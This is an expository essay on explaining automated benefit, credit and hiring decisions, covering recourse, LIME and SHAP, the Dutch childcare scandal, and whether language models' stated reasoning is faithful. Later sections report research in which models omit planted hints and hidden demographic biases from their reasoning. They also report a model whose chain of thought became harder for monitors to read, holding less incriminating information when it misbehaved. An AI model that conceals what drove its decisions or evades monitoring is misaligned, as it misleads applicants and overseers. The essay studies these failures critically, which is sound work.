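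Even a correct search doesn't settle what the family should do. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that counterfactual explanations show people what circumstances they need to reach, but not how to reach them. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, give the example of someone who needs a higher income to get credit. If he moves to a better-paid job, he may still be refused credit because the lender also counts length of employment, which starts again from zero.

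Public housing has the same problem. HUD's definition of net family assets, in eCFR's *Section 8 and Public Housing, and Other HUD Assisted Housing*, generally includes property that the family can sell. Selling the home removes one obstacle, but the proceeds still count towards the asset limit. Giving the money to relatives doesn't solve this straight away, because the authority also counts assets that the family disposed of below market value in the two years before it applied. The simplified rules in Arunkumar V's study treat the assets and the home as separate facts, so an explanation could pass the test and still leave the family with a hard practical problem.

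Advice can also go out of date. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) notes that methods for producing such advice usually assume the model stays the same and only the applicant's actions change anything. Barocas and colleagues report a proposal to treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise, so that a lender would have to approve anyone who made the recommended changes, even if its model had changed since. A housing authority would find such a promise harder to keep, because it can't waive a new federal rule.

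A housing refusal under fixed rules can be both complete and short, because it only needs to list the conditions that the family failed. In the example there are two, and both fit in one sentence. The usual defence of short notices, that complete ones would overwhelm people, is therefore much weaker here than for a credit model, which may weigh a very large number of facts. Barocas and colleagues accept that an explanation suggesting changes to every fact in a large model would be overwhelming, but they also warn that a partial explanation lets the decision-maker choose what to leave out.

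A longer list of reasons should start with any that the applicant can't change, such as a lifetime registration as a sex offender, and say that it can't be changed, because fixing the others would be wasted effort. In the study's public housing rules, unchangeable facts alone were enough for a refusal in 86% of the cases with several reasons, though this figure again counts every combination equally. Arunkumar V did not test whether models tell such applicants that nothing they change will help.

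The most dependable source for the list of reasons is the program that made the decision. When the same three small models were given every reason the program had found, they wrote recourse-valid explanations 95% of the time on average, compared with 23% to 40% under the standard instruction. Without the rules, the rate for Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model in the study, fell from 97% to 58%, and from 100% to 15% on public housing.

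For this to work, the program has to check every condition, even after the applicant has failed one. If it stops at the first failure, as the tool in Arden's case did, the letter will be misleading even if the model copies the program's record perfectly. Checking the remaining conditions takes almost no extra work if the facts are already in the file. If officials would first have to value a house or verify a lease, the authority may reasonably stop early, but it should then tell the applicant in the letter which conditions nobody has checked.

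## When a statistical score decides and the explanation is an approximation

A program that applies fixed rules can list every condition an applicant failed, but a scoring model can't, because it calculates a total instead of checking separate conditions.

### From old files to a score

To build a fraud score, an office collects past claims and labels each one "overpaid" or "correct". Training adjusts the model until the overpaid claims tend to get high scores. Many such models consist of hundreds of small decision trees, each adding or subtracting a few points depending on two or three facts. For a new claim, the program adds up the points and compares the total with a cut-off. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register describes a tax algorithm that sorts applications in a similar way, clearing some to be issued automatically and leaving the rest for a staff member to assess.

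Even if the office printed out every tree, it would not have a legal reason for its decision. A legal reason shows how a rule applies to a fact, as when Ruth Arden's savings mattered because her scheme had a savings limit. A score depends on how often a fact appeared among past overpaid claims. If parents who paid their childminder in cash turned up more often among those claims, paying in cash raises a claim's score, even if no rule forbids it. The labels can be misleading too. Suppose investigators used to concentrate on one district, and the office labelled every unchecked claim as correct. The model would then give that district's residents higher scores, even if they were no more likely to be overpaid than anyone else.

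A parent who learns that cash payments raised her score can confirm that she pays in cash, but she can't tell from that whether she was entitled to the money.

### Fitting a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), one of the two main methods for explaining such scores. The program makes many copies of one applicant's file, changes some facts in each, and runs the scoring model on all of them. It then looks for a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few facts, that comes close to the model's scores, especially for the copies most like the real file. The weights in that formula are the explanation of the applicant's score.

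Joan Pryce, an invented parent, pays her childminder in cash and claims more than 40 hours of care a week. Her score is 75, and the office suspends payments to parents who score above 50. The model adds 30 points only when both facts are present, so she would score 45 if either or both were absent.

Her two facts allow only four combinations. If LIME weights all four equally, the best formula gives each fact 15 points. If it gives almost no weight to the copy with neither fact, which resembles her file least, each fact gets nearly 30. The second formula correctly predicts what happens if she changes one fact, but it also predicts that changing both would take off 60 points, twice the 30 points the model added. Which explanation she gets depends on how quickly the weights fall as copies differ more from her file, and the programmer chooses that rate.

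### Sharing the score out among the facts

The other method comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out a way to divide a group's gains among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted it into a tool called SHAP. Start with a comparison file and put in the applicant's facts one at a time, noting how much the score rises with each. Do this in every possible order. A fact's Shapley value is its average rise:

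φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of facts that leaves out fact i, including the empty group. Here n is the total number of facts, |S| is the number of facts in S, and v(S) is the score when only the facts in S have the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the facts in which exactly the facts in S come before fact i.

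Pryce has two facts, so there are two orders. If cash goes in first, it adds nothing, and if it goes in second, it adds 30:

φ(cash) = ½ × (45 − 45) + ½ × (75 − 45) = 15

The long hours also get 15 points. The credits add up to the 30 points that needed explaining, and two facts with the same role get the same credit. Those rules divide the points fairly, but Pryce needs to know how to get her payments back.

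Suppose the office writes that cash payments contributed 15 points to her score of 75, and long hours another 15. She subtracts 15, gets 60, and concludes that paying by bank transfer won't be enough, so she also gives up a day's work to cut the hours of care. But paying by bank transfer alone would have lowered her score to 45. In a 2025 ruling on credit scores, the EU Court of Justice suggested telling people how a change in their data would have changed the result. This kind of explanation would have helped her more.

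The same credits fit models that work quite differently:

| How the model treats the two facts | Credit for each | Score after changing one | Score after changing both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adds 30 only if both are present | 15 | 45 | 45 |
| Adds 15 for each | 15 | 60 | 45 |
| Adds 30 if at least one is present | 15 | 75 | 45 |

If the last row described the model, fixing one problem would not help Pryce, just as it would not help the family with too many assets and a suitable home. The letter would be the same in all three cases.

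The credits also depend on the comparison file. The calculation above compared Pryce with someone for whom neither fact is true, but many programs average over a group of other applicants. If half of that group pay in cash and none claim long hours, her credits become 7.5 for cash and 22.5 for hours, although neither her file nor the model has changed. With many facts, the number of groups of facts S becomes very large (20 facts give more than a million), so programs often estimate the credits from a sample of those groups.

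Douglas (2025) warns in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* that LIME and Shapley values only approximate a model's reasoning, with no guarantee of accuracy or consistency, and that the approximations get worse as models become more complex. The warning is fair, but it doesn't apply to Pryce's case. Her credits of 15 were exact. They misled her because they showed how the points were divided when she needed to know what to change.

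### Explanations that disagree, and explanations that deceive

LIME with its narrow setting gave each of Pryce's facts nearly 30, while the Shapley method gave each 15. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues compared popular methods on real data and interviewed data scientists. They found that such conflicts are common in practice and that the data scientists often had no principled way to decide which method to believe. An office in that position could pick the explanation that is easiest to defend.

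A dishonest developer could go further and design a model to produce misleading explanations, as Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). LIME and SHAP both test a model on artificial files, many of which look unlike any real person's, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. The researchers built a model that first classified each file as real or artificial. In one experiment with criminal defendants' files, it used race to score those it classified as real and a harmless input to score the rest. The explanations then tended to attribute the scores to the harmless input, though SHAP was harder to fool than LIME.

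Aïvodji and colleagues showed in *Fairwashing* (2019) that a misleading explanation can make a discriminatory model look fairer than it is. They searched many short lists of rules for one that agreed with the model in most cases but looked much fairer, and found such lists for data on income and on reoffending. An authority could publish one as an honest summary of its system, and outsiders who couldn't run the system themselves would struggle to show that the summary was misleading.

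These experiments are several years old, and they required someone who intended to deceive. They don't show how often public authorities deceive people this way. But they mean that an auditor can't clear a model of discrimination just because nationality is missing from its explanations.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2024) later showed in *Explainability Is Not a Game* that Shapley values can mislead even when they are exact and no one is trying to deceive. The values can give more credit to a fact that belongs to no minimal reason for the outcome than to one that does. "Reason" here means much the same as in the last section, a set of facts that is enough by itself. In *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025), they and Létoffé proposed a new definition that avoids the known failures of this kind, which should stop irrelevant facts from topping the list. It wouldn't help Pryce, because any Shapley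 method gives equal credit to facts with interchangeable roles, so the first and last rows of the table would still look the same.

### A rationale written for somebody else's score

In *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, Pasquale and Malgieri (2024) argue that an office should not skip these methods and ask a language model to write the reasons. They imagine a system that scores disability claims by how closely their wording resembles that of successful past claims. This system would go much further than the software the US Social Security Administration already uses, which searches applications for the names of certain grave diseases and speeds up those claims.

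In one example, a claimant needs 100 points to qualify. She loses 50 if her medical record says she can walk, because walking suggests she could work. If the record adds that she uses a walker and can only go 300 feet, she loses 25. An official could explain these deductions. But a system trained on a large number of past cases might deduct 20 points in one set of circumstances and 30 in another, with exceptions to each, because that pattern best fits the old decisions. Eventually nobody can explain in words why she fell short of 100.

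At that point the office might train a chatbot on past written decisions and have it write an opinion to match the score. The chatbot could cite precedents and point out similarities with earlier cases. Pasquale and Malgieri warn about invented facts and bias, but say that fixing those would not be enough, because the opinion would still be written to fit a result the score had already decided. They call such explanations "misleading post hoc constructs".

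They base this partly on word prediction, but a person who saw only the file and the total would be no better able to say what had produced the total. The stronger argument is that the score is final before the chatbot starts writing, and the chatbot had no part in producing it. If the score had gone the other way, the chatbot could have written an equally good opinion for the opposite result. Giving it a list of Shapley credits would tie the letter more closely to the score, but the letter would then repeat Pryce's misleading 15s.

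Pasquale and Malgieri discuss an opposing proposal by the law professor Eugene Volokh, who would accept AI-written rationales that are indistinguishable from those of expert human judges. That test of plausibility might be reasonable for a draft that a judge uses to express her own reasoning, but when a statistical score decides, no judge has done any reasoning.

Pasquale and Malgieri allow one exception. Among about a million US disability applicants in one study, 36% were approved at first and 59% in the end, so more than 200,000 people probably waited for benefits they were due. Some applicants die waiting. Pasquale and Malgieri would therefore let a scoring system grant the most urgent and obvious claims without giving individual reasons, subject to regular audits and a public statement of how the system works. They would not let it refuse any claim that is even minimally plausible.

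This helps the people the system selects, but it is less neutral towards the others than it looks. A system that matches wording will favour claimants whose doctors write the way doctors in successful cases wrote. Someone equally ill, with a brief or unusual medical record, would wait in the ordinary queue and never receive a letter explaining why. The audits would have to include the claims the system did not select.

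### Models simple enough to read

Douglas would avoid the problem by limiting fully automated decisions to models people can follow, such as a decision tree for loans, where a lender can trace the path from income and credit history to the answer. He accepts that complex models tend to be more accurate, but thinks the lost accuracy matters less than it seems, because he would also rule out automated decisions based on predictions of what a person will choose to do. That would exclude many risk scores, such as those predicting whether someone will drop out of university or default on a loan.

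In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table, simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones. In one of her examples, three short rules using age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as a commercial tool used in American courts. She also points out that an explanation that always matched the complex model could replace it with something readable, and that any explanation that doesn't always match is wrong about some people.

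Benefit files are mostly facts in a table, so her argument applies well there. It applies less well to scanned letters or free text, where simple models tend to perform worse. An office can test this on its own claims by training both kinds of model and comparing them on files not used to train either. If the complex model finds 62 of every 100 overpaid claims and the simple one finds 60, the office can weigh the two extra cases against being unable to explain the other 60. If the simple model finds only 35, using it means either missing many overpayments or investigating many more families to find them.

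A readable model can still be unfair. According to the Dutch register's entry, the tax administration prevents direct discrimination by leaving out protected personal data, but a postcode or a foreign bank account can stand in for nationality. A readable model also does not supply a legal ground for refusing anyone. However, if nationality adds ten points to a score, the official and the claimant's lawyer can both see this without relying on a second program.

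### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Cofone writes in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* that the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm for most of the 2010s to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. He says the algorithm gave higher risk scores to families with certain characteristics, including dual nationality. The Dutch data protection authority, which investigated in 2020, instead described the input as whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The civil servants who reviewed flagged claims could not read the model and had no information about what had raised the score.

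Parents learned even less. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials asked parents for more evidence and often didn't answer when parents asked what was missing. A parent who couldn't prove that she had paid a small part of the costs might have to repay a whole year's benefit. A letter about a missing receipt could therefore accurately state why the official stopped the money without mentioning why he had opened the file. A family missing the same receipt but with a lower score would have kept its benefit.

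In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee concluded that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It criticised lawmakers and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021. The data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

The usual figure for the damage is 26,000 families wrongly accused, but the algorithm can't account for all of them. IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid* dates the accusations from 2005 to 2019, so some came years before the model. The number of parents compensated is an even poorer guide to the damage. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) cites a report by the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry had paid at least 20,000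 parents who were not really victims. NRC based its report on internal documents and seven people closely involved.

A list beside each score showing how much each factor contributed might have revealed the role of nationality to the first official who read it. It would not have softened the repayment rule or made anyone answer the parents' questions. *How government and AI cannot be allied* blames a "culture of irresponsibility" that came with the fraud-detection system, and concludes that explainable AI alone can't prevent such a disaster. That seems right about the harsh treatment of the parents, but it underrates how much officials could have objected to if they had seen what the scores were based on.

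People who suspect that the authority once marked them as a fraud risk are still trying to find out whether it did. When two of them asked in 2021, the minister's staff searched only one old register and systems closely resembling it. In September 2026 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, ordered a full search, according to *Niederlande*, a report on the small German news site F-NEWS. Metro's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026) reports that in November the data protection authority said the tax administration still could not show that humans were meaningfully involved when it used algorithms and was doing too little to prevent discrimination in its automated selection criteria.

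The separate agency that now pays the benefits also uses a model to pick out parents, but to help them. Since 2022 the agency has offered a personal adviser to parents who the model predicts may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit. More than 1,800 had accepted by June 2024. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that the agency has still not entered the algorithm in the public register. The national audit office warned in 2025 that colleagues who investigate abuse could read the advisers' notes. A parent might accept the offer without knowing why the agency chose her or who would read what she told the adviser.

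## When a language model recommends the decision and states its own reasoning

A scoring model produces only a number, so an office that wants reasons has to get them from somewhere else. A language model can recommend a refusal and give reasons in the same text, as Nevada planned for its unemployment appeals. The official doesn't need a second program and can ask follow-up questions. But the process that generates the text doesn't check whether those reasons match what led to the recommendation.

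### Three texts about one decision

Samir Haddad, an invented claimant, left a warehouse job, and the state refused him unemployment benefits. On appeal, a model receives the hearing transcript and first works through the case in writing, producing what researchers call a chain of thought. In it, the model notes that Haddad's shifts moved to nights, that he has a young daughter and that he never asked for a transfer. It then recommends that the referee deny the claim, giving as its rationale that he left without asking for a transfer. The next day the referee asks whether his failure to request a transfer was really decisive, and the model writes an explanation.

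The chain of thought can affect the recommendation because the model predicts every later word partly from it. But the model also uses the whole transcript, and its calculations may favour denial before it writes any reasoning. The rationale in the draft can affect the recommendation only if it comes before the word "deny". The explanation written the next day comes too late to affect it. The model keeps no record of what led to the recommendation, so it writes an explanation that fits the transcript and its own earlier text. It could do the same for a decision it had no part in. The prompts in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, state a decision that is already final and ask only for a justification.

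The referee may not see the model's actual chain of thought either. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that some companies release only a summary of it. A summary may drop the model's hedging and changes of direction, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. For example, it could leave out that the model first recommended granting Haddad's claim and then reversed itself, which the referee would want to know.

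Even a complete chain of thought can be unfaithful. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways this happens. The model may settle on an answer early and then write reasoning that leads to it. It may need the extra computation it gets from writing more words, even though the words don't describe that computation. Or the exact wording may carry information that a human reader can't see.

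Researchers test for these three failures separately. They change a fact in the prompt and, if the answer changes, check whether the stated reasoning mentions that fact. They delete or alter part of the reasoning to see whether the answer depended on it. They also reword the reasoning without changing its meaning, because a drop in performance would suggest that the original wording contained hidden information. Passing one of these tests is evidence about one kind of failure on one kind of task, and Davies and Bearman stress that no single test catches all three.

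*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that didn't. Ruth Arden's letter was both, because it omitted her street, which had influenced the decision, and cited savings that had made no difference. Most experiments look for omissions, so a model that passes them may still cite reasons that didn't influence its answer.

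### Planted hints

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added a cue to the prompt that pushed a model towards a particular answer, then read the model's chain of thought. It often argued for that answer without mentioning the cue. Some of the questions drew on social stereotypes. According to *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, the models frequently gave the stereotyped answer and justified it on other grounds.

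*Walk the Talk?* (2025) shows how such a question works, using examples inspired by Turpin and colleagues. Two people apply for a nursing job, and the prompt gives their ages and genders along with weak evidence for each, such as a pleasant personality. The weak evidence gives the model a respectable reason to cite. The paper compares the factors that the model's explanation implies were important with those that actually affected its answer. An official's file nearly always contains similar weak evidence. If a model leans against Haddad for an irrelevant reason, the transcript will contain a better-sounding one for it to cite.

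Turpin and colleagues tested models that wrote out their steps because the prompt told them to. Developers later trained "reasoning models" to work through problems at length before answering, and hoped that the written steps would show more accurately how the models reached their answers. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to questions, and found that reasoning models that used a hint often didn't mention it.

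The hint experiments are valuable because the researchers know what they planted. But they are artificial, since a benefits file doesn't contain a note suggesting the right answer. They show that a chain of thought can leave out the decisive factor, but not which factors it will leave out in real cases.

### The same loan application with a different religion

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested language models on work closer to an official's. They had seven models decide 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The loan and university applications were synthetic, and the models could only accept or reject.

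Another language model, rather than the researchers, suggested traits that might matter after reading 30 files from each set without seeing any decisions. For each trait, a program produced two versions of every file it tested, one with the trait and one without it or with its opposite. In one pair of loan applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and rejected the other, and its reasoning didn't cite religion in either case. It treated the applicant's ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable problem in the rejection, and the same ratio as outweighed by good credit in the approval.

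One pair proves little, because a small change in wording can tip a borderline file for no interesting reason. So the researchers counted. Let b be the number of applicants whom the model approved only in the minority-religion version, and c the number whom it approved only in the majority-religion version. If religion made no difference, b and c should be about equal. The test they used, named after the statistician Quinn McNemar, measures how unequal they are:

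(b − c)² / (b + c)

Testing many traits makes it more likely that one will look important by luck, so the researchers required stronger evidence for each. The effect of religion easily met this standard. Claude Sonnet 4 approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often, which is about 92 extra approvals among 2,500 applicants. A result this lopsided would occur by chance about one time in a million.

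The researchers then used another model to check whether the stated reasoning cited the trait in each pair where the decision flipped. They called the trait an "unverbalized bias" if the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of those pairs. For religion, the rate was 12.4%.

That figure makes the model look somewhat worse than it was. A one-in-a-million result corresponds to a McNemar value of about 24. With b − c at about 92, that implies roughly 350 flips, some 220 towards the minority-religion version and 130 the other way. If the 130 were accidents of wording, about 130 of the 220 probably were too, and religion then explains only the remaining 90 or so. A model that cited religion every time it caused a flip would have cited it in about 26% of all flips, which is still below the 30% line. But the reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of flips, or about 43. Even on this generous reading,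 it left religion out in more than half of the 90 or so flips that religion explains.

The researchers found similar gaps elsewhere. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black Americans, usually by 3 to 5 points, without citing gender or race often enough to pass the 30% threshold. Two models gave more loans to people who wrote formally, which should concern any benefits office whose applicants fill in their own forms. The unmentioned gender and race effects all favoured women and minorities, but an explanation that leaves out such an effect is unfaithful whichever group benefits. A man who was denied an interview because of his gender, and was told the reason was his experience, would be as badly informed as a woman in the same position.

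A model can also mention a trait without being honest about it. Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, brought up applicants' likely race far more often than the other models, sometimes only to call it "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The test counts such a denial as a mention, so the model passes even if race did affect the decision. A refusal letter telling the applicant that her nationality played no part would also pass, even if that were false.

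Arcuschin and colleagues checked their method by instructing a model to favour certain traits and hide that it was doing so. They detected 85% of these hidden preferences. When they told the model to state its preference openly, they never wrongly flagged the preference as hidden. The method's main weakness is that the paired files may differ in more than the intended trait, because the program that rewrites an application to change one trait may change something else too. The researchers discarded 42% of the proposed traits for that reason and accept that some flawed pairs probably got through.

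### Other tests of hiring, lending and benefits

Karvonen and Marks (2025) had earlier examined flipped decisions more closely in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They changed the names on real résumés and told the models not to discriminate. The instruction worked when the prompt was bare. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 points.

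In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet, running as a reasoning model, selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision flipped on 63 résumés, and its reasoning acknowledged race or gender for none of them. Some of those flips may have been random, but the gap is too large for all of them to have been.

Karvonen and Marks also found patterns of internal activity that corresponded to race and gender in several models whose developers publish the weights. When they neutralised these patterns and ran the résumés again, the gaps shrank to under 2.5 points, and usually to under 1. This is better evidence of what caused the gaps than anything a model could write about itself, but most offices can't collect it. Liao and Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, note that outsiders can only test proprietary models by giving them inputs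 and looking at the outputs.

A more recent study found no such gaps. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, changing only the applicant's name. None of the 36 comparisons they had fixed in advance showed a reliable difference. They also planted disparities of known size to make sure their method could detect them.

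The studies used different models and prompts, so both results may be right. Karvonen and Marks could make a gap appear or vanish by rewording the instructions, which fits Vohra and Ravikiran's conclusion that the design of an audit affects its result more than demographic bias does. If an applicant's name has no effect, reasoning that doesn't mention it is faithful on that point. But Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models favoured whichever candidate came first in a list, and that this effect was as large as any demographic effect they measured. If an office asked a model to rank grant applications, the model's stated reasons would probably not mention that the order of the applications had affected the ranking.

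Tests closer to government work have not yet compared stated reasons with what influenced each decision. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) tested only the models' answers. It asked them 100 questions about eligibility for government benefits and measured how often the proportion of "yes" answers changed with the identity of the person asking.

*Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) had models choose between immigrants. In an interview, GPT-3.5 stated that gender should not influence such decisions. Gender and country of origin were in fact among the least influential factors, although the models still showed some bias towards more privileged groups. Even the agreement on gender is weak evidence of what a refusal letter would contain, because GPT-3.5 stated a general principle rather than a reason for refusing a particular person. No one seems to have published a test on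 asylum or benefit claims like the one Arcuschin and colleagues ran on loans.

### When the model needs its working

A model can reach a decision in all of these tasks without much reasoning. It is easy to write two paragraphs for or against interviewing a reasonable candidate. Another kind of task requires more reasoning in the chain of thought.

Suppose Haddad was overpaid during 14 weeks in which he had two part-time jobs, a different allowance each month and one week of sick pay. A model that can't do the whole sum in one step has to write down the intermediate totals and use them, so the written working is part of the calculation. If it writes that he earned 310 in week six, the later totals depend on that figure, and an official can check it.

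*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) draws this distinction between reasoning that rationalises an answer and reasoning that computes it, and its title states the main result. To explain their own finding, Karvonen and Marks similarly suggest that a model's written reasoning may be fairly faithful on hard problems but can leave out whatever drove its choice when it assesses résumés. They also found that the reasoning could affect decisions even on résumés. In one setting, three models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they could answer only yes or no, and no measurable gap when they reasoned first. The gap returned when the prompt limited selection to the top 10% of candidates.

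This is reassuring for calculations, but less so for most contested refusals. Whether Haddad had a good reason to leave his job, or whether an asylum claimant is credible, is a matter of judgement, and a model can reach a view on it without writing anything down. A single decision can also involve both calculation and judgement. The working for the overpayment might show the arithmetic accurately but leave out why the model treated Haddad as dishonest rather than just confused. Arcuschin and colleagues point out more generally that working can be necessary for an answer without containing everything that went into it.

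Training a model to reason didn't obviously make it more likely to mention its biases in an experiment with loan files. Researchers compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with a similar model that lacked this training. Both models cited about 97% of the traits being tested as possible biases often enough for the researchers to filter them out, and both had the same number of unmentioned biases.

Some evidence about self-explanations is also encouraging. Davies and Bearman cite *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, an evaluation of 18 leading models by Mayne and colleagues. Its subtitle reports that self-explanations "help predict model behavior". An explanation can do that without being complete. If the model tells Haddad's referee that a transfer request would have changed the outcome, and such statements are usually true, the referee has learned something. But the same research group earlier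 found that models can't reliably identify the smallest change that would reverse their answer, according to Arcuschin and colleagues. The referee would do better to add a transfer request to the case and run it again.

### What happened to monitorability in 2026

AI companies read chains of thought to catch models that are cheating on a task or doing something dangerous. They usually have another model, called a monitor, do the reading. Monitorability is how well the monitor can detect the behaviour it is meant to detect.

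In September 2026 OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with its earlier models. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes an explanation from Astra's system card (the safety document that accompanies a model): when Astra misbehaved in tests, its chain of thought contained less incriminating information. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, monitors given the full context did significantly worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of output.

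OpenAI reported, however, that it had seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text. It also said the evidence that Astra could evade monitoring came largely from tests in which the model was instructed to try, and that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. But OpenAI also tested Astra without any such instruction, and results on its standard evaluations declined too.

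Other developers have reported mixed results. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models, but found its reasoning readable and found no spontaneous concealment in it. Anthropic's audits keep finding some unfaithful reasoning, though less in more powerful models. The companies measure different things in different ways, so nobody can rank them. None of the three publishes a full set of faithfulness tests.

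These results don't give an error rate for refusal letters. OpenAI tested whether a monitor could catch misbehaviour, and such a monitor wouldn't look for a model quietly giving weight to an applicant's address. More importantly for a public office, OpenAI said that the set of tasks Astra can complete without any chain of thought "is greatly expanded". If a model can work out Haddad's 14 weeks in one step, the totals it writes down may no longer be the ones it used. The reassuring results about necessary working apply only to tasks a model can't do without writing out the steps, so they could cover less of an office's work each time the office upgrades its model.

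Li and colleagues warn against treating monitorability as a substitute for faithfulness, and ran two studies to show that each can occur without evidence of the other. In one, models analysed computer code for security flaws. Altering a pattern of internal activity linked to identifying a flaw changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random alterations, which is modest evidence that the stated step affected the verdict. But a jury of three language models, which had the code, the reasoning and the correct answer, graded the analyses less accurately than if it had marked them all correct. It marked only 4 of the 34 wrong analyses as wrong.

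According to one of the analyses it accepted, certain characters in a text would make a program write past the end of its allotted memory. The argument sounded expert, but two human reviewers rejected it because the program stops reading at those characters.

In the other study, the prompt included a hint from a supposed authority. A monitor correctly separated the answers that had changed from those that hadn't, but a simple rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well. The monitor's success therefore didn't show that the reasoning gave it any extra information. Seven attempts to find a compact mechanism for the hint's influence inside the model also failed. The influence may have been spread across many parts of the model, so these failures don't show that the reasoning was unfaithful, but its faithfulness remained unproven.

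### Predicting a decision, justifying it and explaining it

Offices also use models to write up decisions that officials have made, and then the reasons are supposed to be the official's rather than the model's. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026), a position paper about using language models to study human choices, separates three achievements that are easy to confuse here.

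A language model explains a person's choice only if there is evidence that its account identifies what actually produced the choice. A model can predict the choice, or write a coherent and plausible rationale for it, without meeting that standard. Wang argues that current models have been shown to do both, and sometimes to suggest explanations worth testing, but not yet to explain choices.

Wang's example is a study in which a model predicts how people choose between gambles and writes reasons for their choices. Suppose it correctly predicts that someone will turn down a bet, and writes that she dislikes losses more than she likes gains of the same size. She might equally have turned it down because she disliked uncertainty or noticed only the largest number on the page. A program that predicted her choice from general patterns and then added a textbook phrase could have produced the same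 answer.

To rule that out, Wang asks researchers to specify what the account is meant to identify, and to find evidence that someone inventing a plausible story couldn't produce. They could offer her bets where disliking losses and disliking uncertainty lead to different choices. If her choices match the account, it is more credible, but only for choices like hers in that kind of task.

The same test would work on Haddad's referee. Suppose a model trained on her old rulings predicts 90 of her next 100 correctly, and her colleagues find its rationales convincing. Someone could tell the model that she had granted the claims she in fact denied, and ask for rationales again. If the new rationales are equally convincing, her colleagues' approval doesn't show that the original ones identified her reasons. Comparing her rulings in cases that differ only in whether the worker asked for a transfer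 would show much more about her reasons.

Wang considers the objection that an explanation is anything that helps people understand, challenge or act on a decision. A clear letter giving the correct legal ground would count as an explanation on that view, and Wang accepts that label for that purpose. Wang also accepts that people's accounts of their own choices are often selective, but sees this as a reason to test those accounts too.

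When an office has a model write up its officials' decisions, even perfect faithfulness in the sense of the earlier experiments would not be enough. The model's working could show exactly how it produced the sentence about the transfer, but the referee might have denied the claim because she didn't believe Haddad about the night shifts.

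## How much the law requires reasons to say

Suppose the referee signs the model's draft unchanged, and Haddad receives this letter:

> You left your job at the warehouse on 3 March. A worker who resigns can receive benefits only if he had good cause and first took reasonable steps to keep the job. You did not ask your employer to move you to the day shift. We therefore find that you left without good cause, and we dismiss your appeal.

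Every fact in the letter is true, but it leaves out Haddad's main argument. He told the referee at the hearing that he saw no point in asking to join the day shift because his supervisor had announced that it was full.

Whether a court would accept the letter depends on how much explanation the law requires. Testing Haddad's letter under US federal, British, Canadian and EU law shows how those standards differ, but not how his case would end, because a court in his own state would apply that state's law.

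### United States: connecting the facts to the choice

The Administrative Procedure Act usually requires a US federal agency that denies a written request to give a brief statement of its grounds. It also requires courts to set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or capricious. The Supreme Court explained what that phrase means in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). An agency had dropped a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, because it doubted the belts would do much good. The Court rejected the decision, partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. It held that an agency must show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made.

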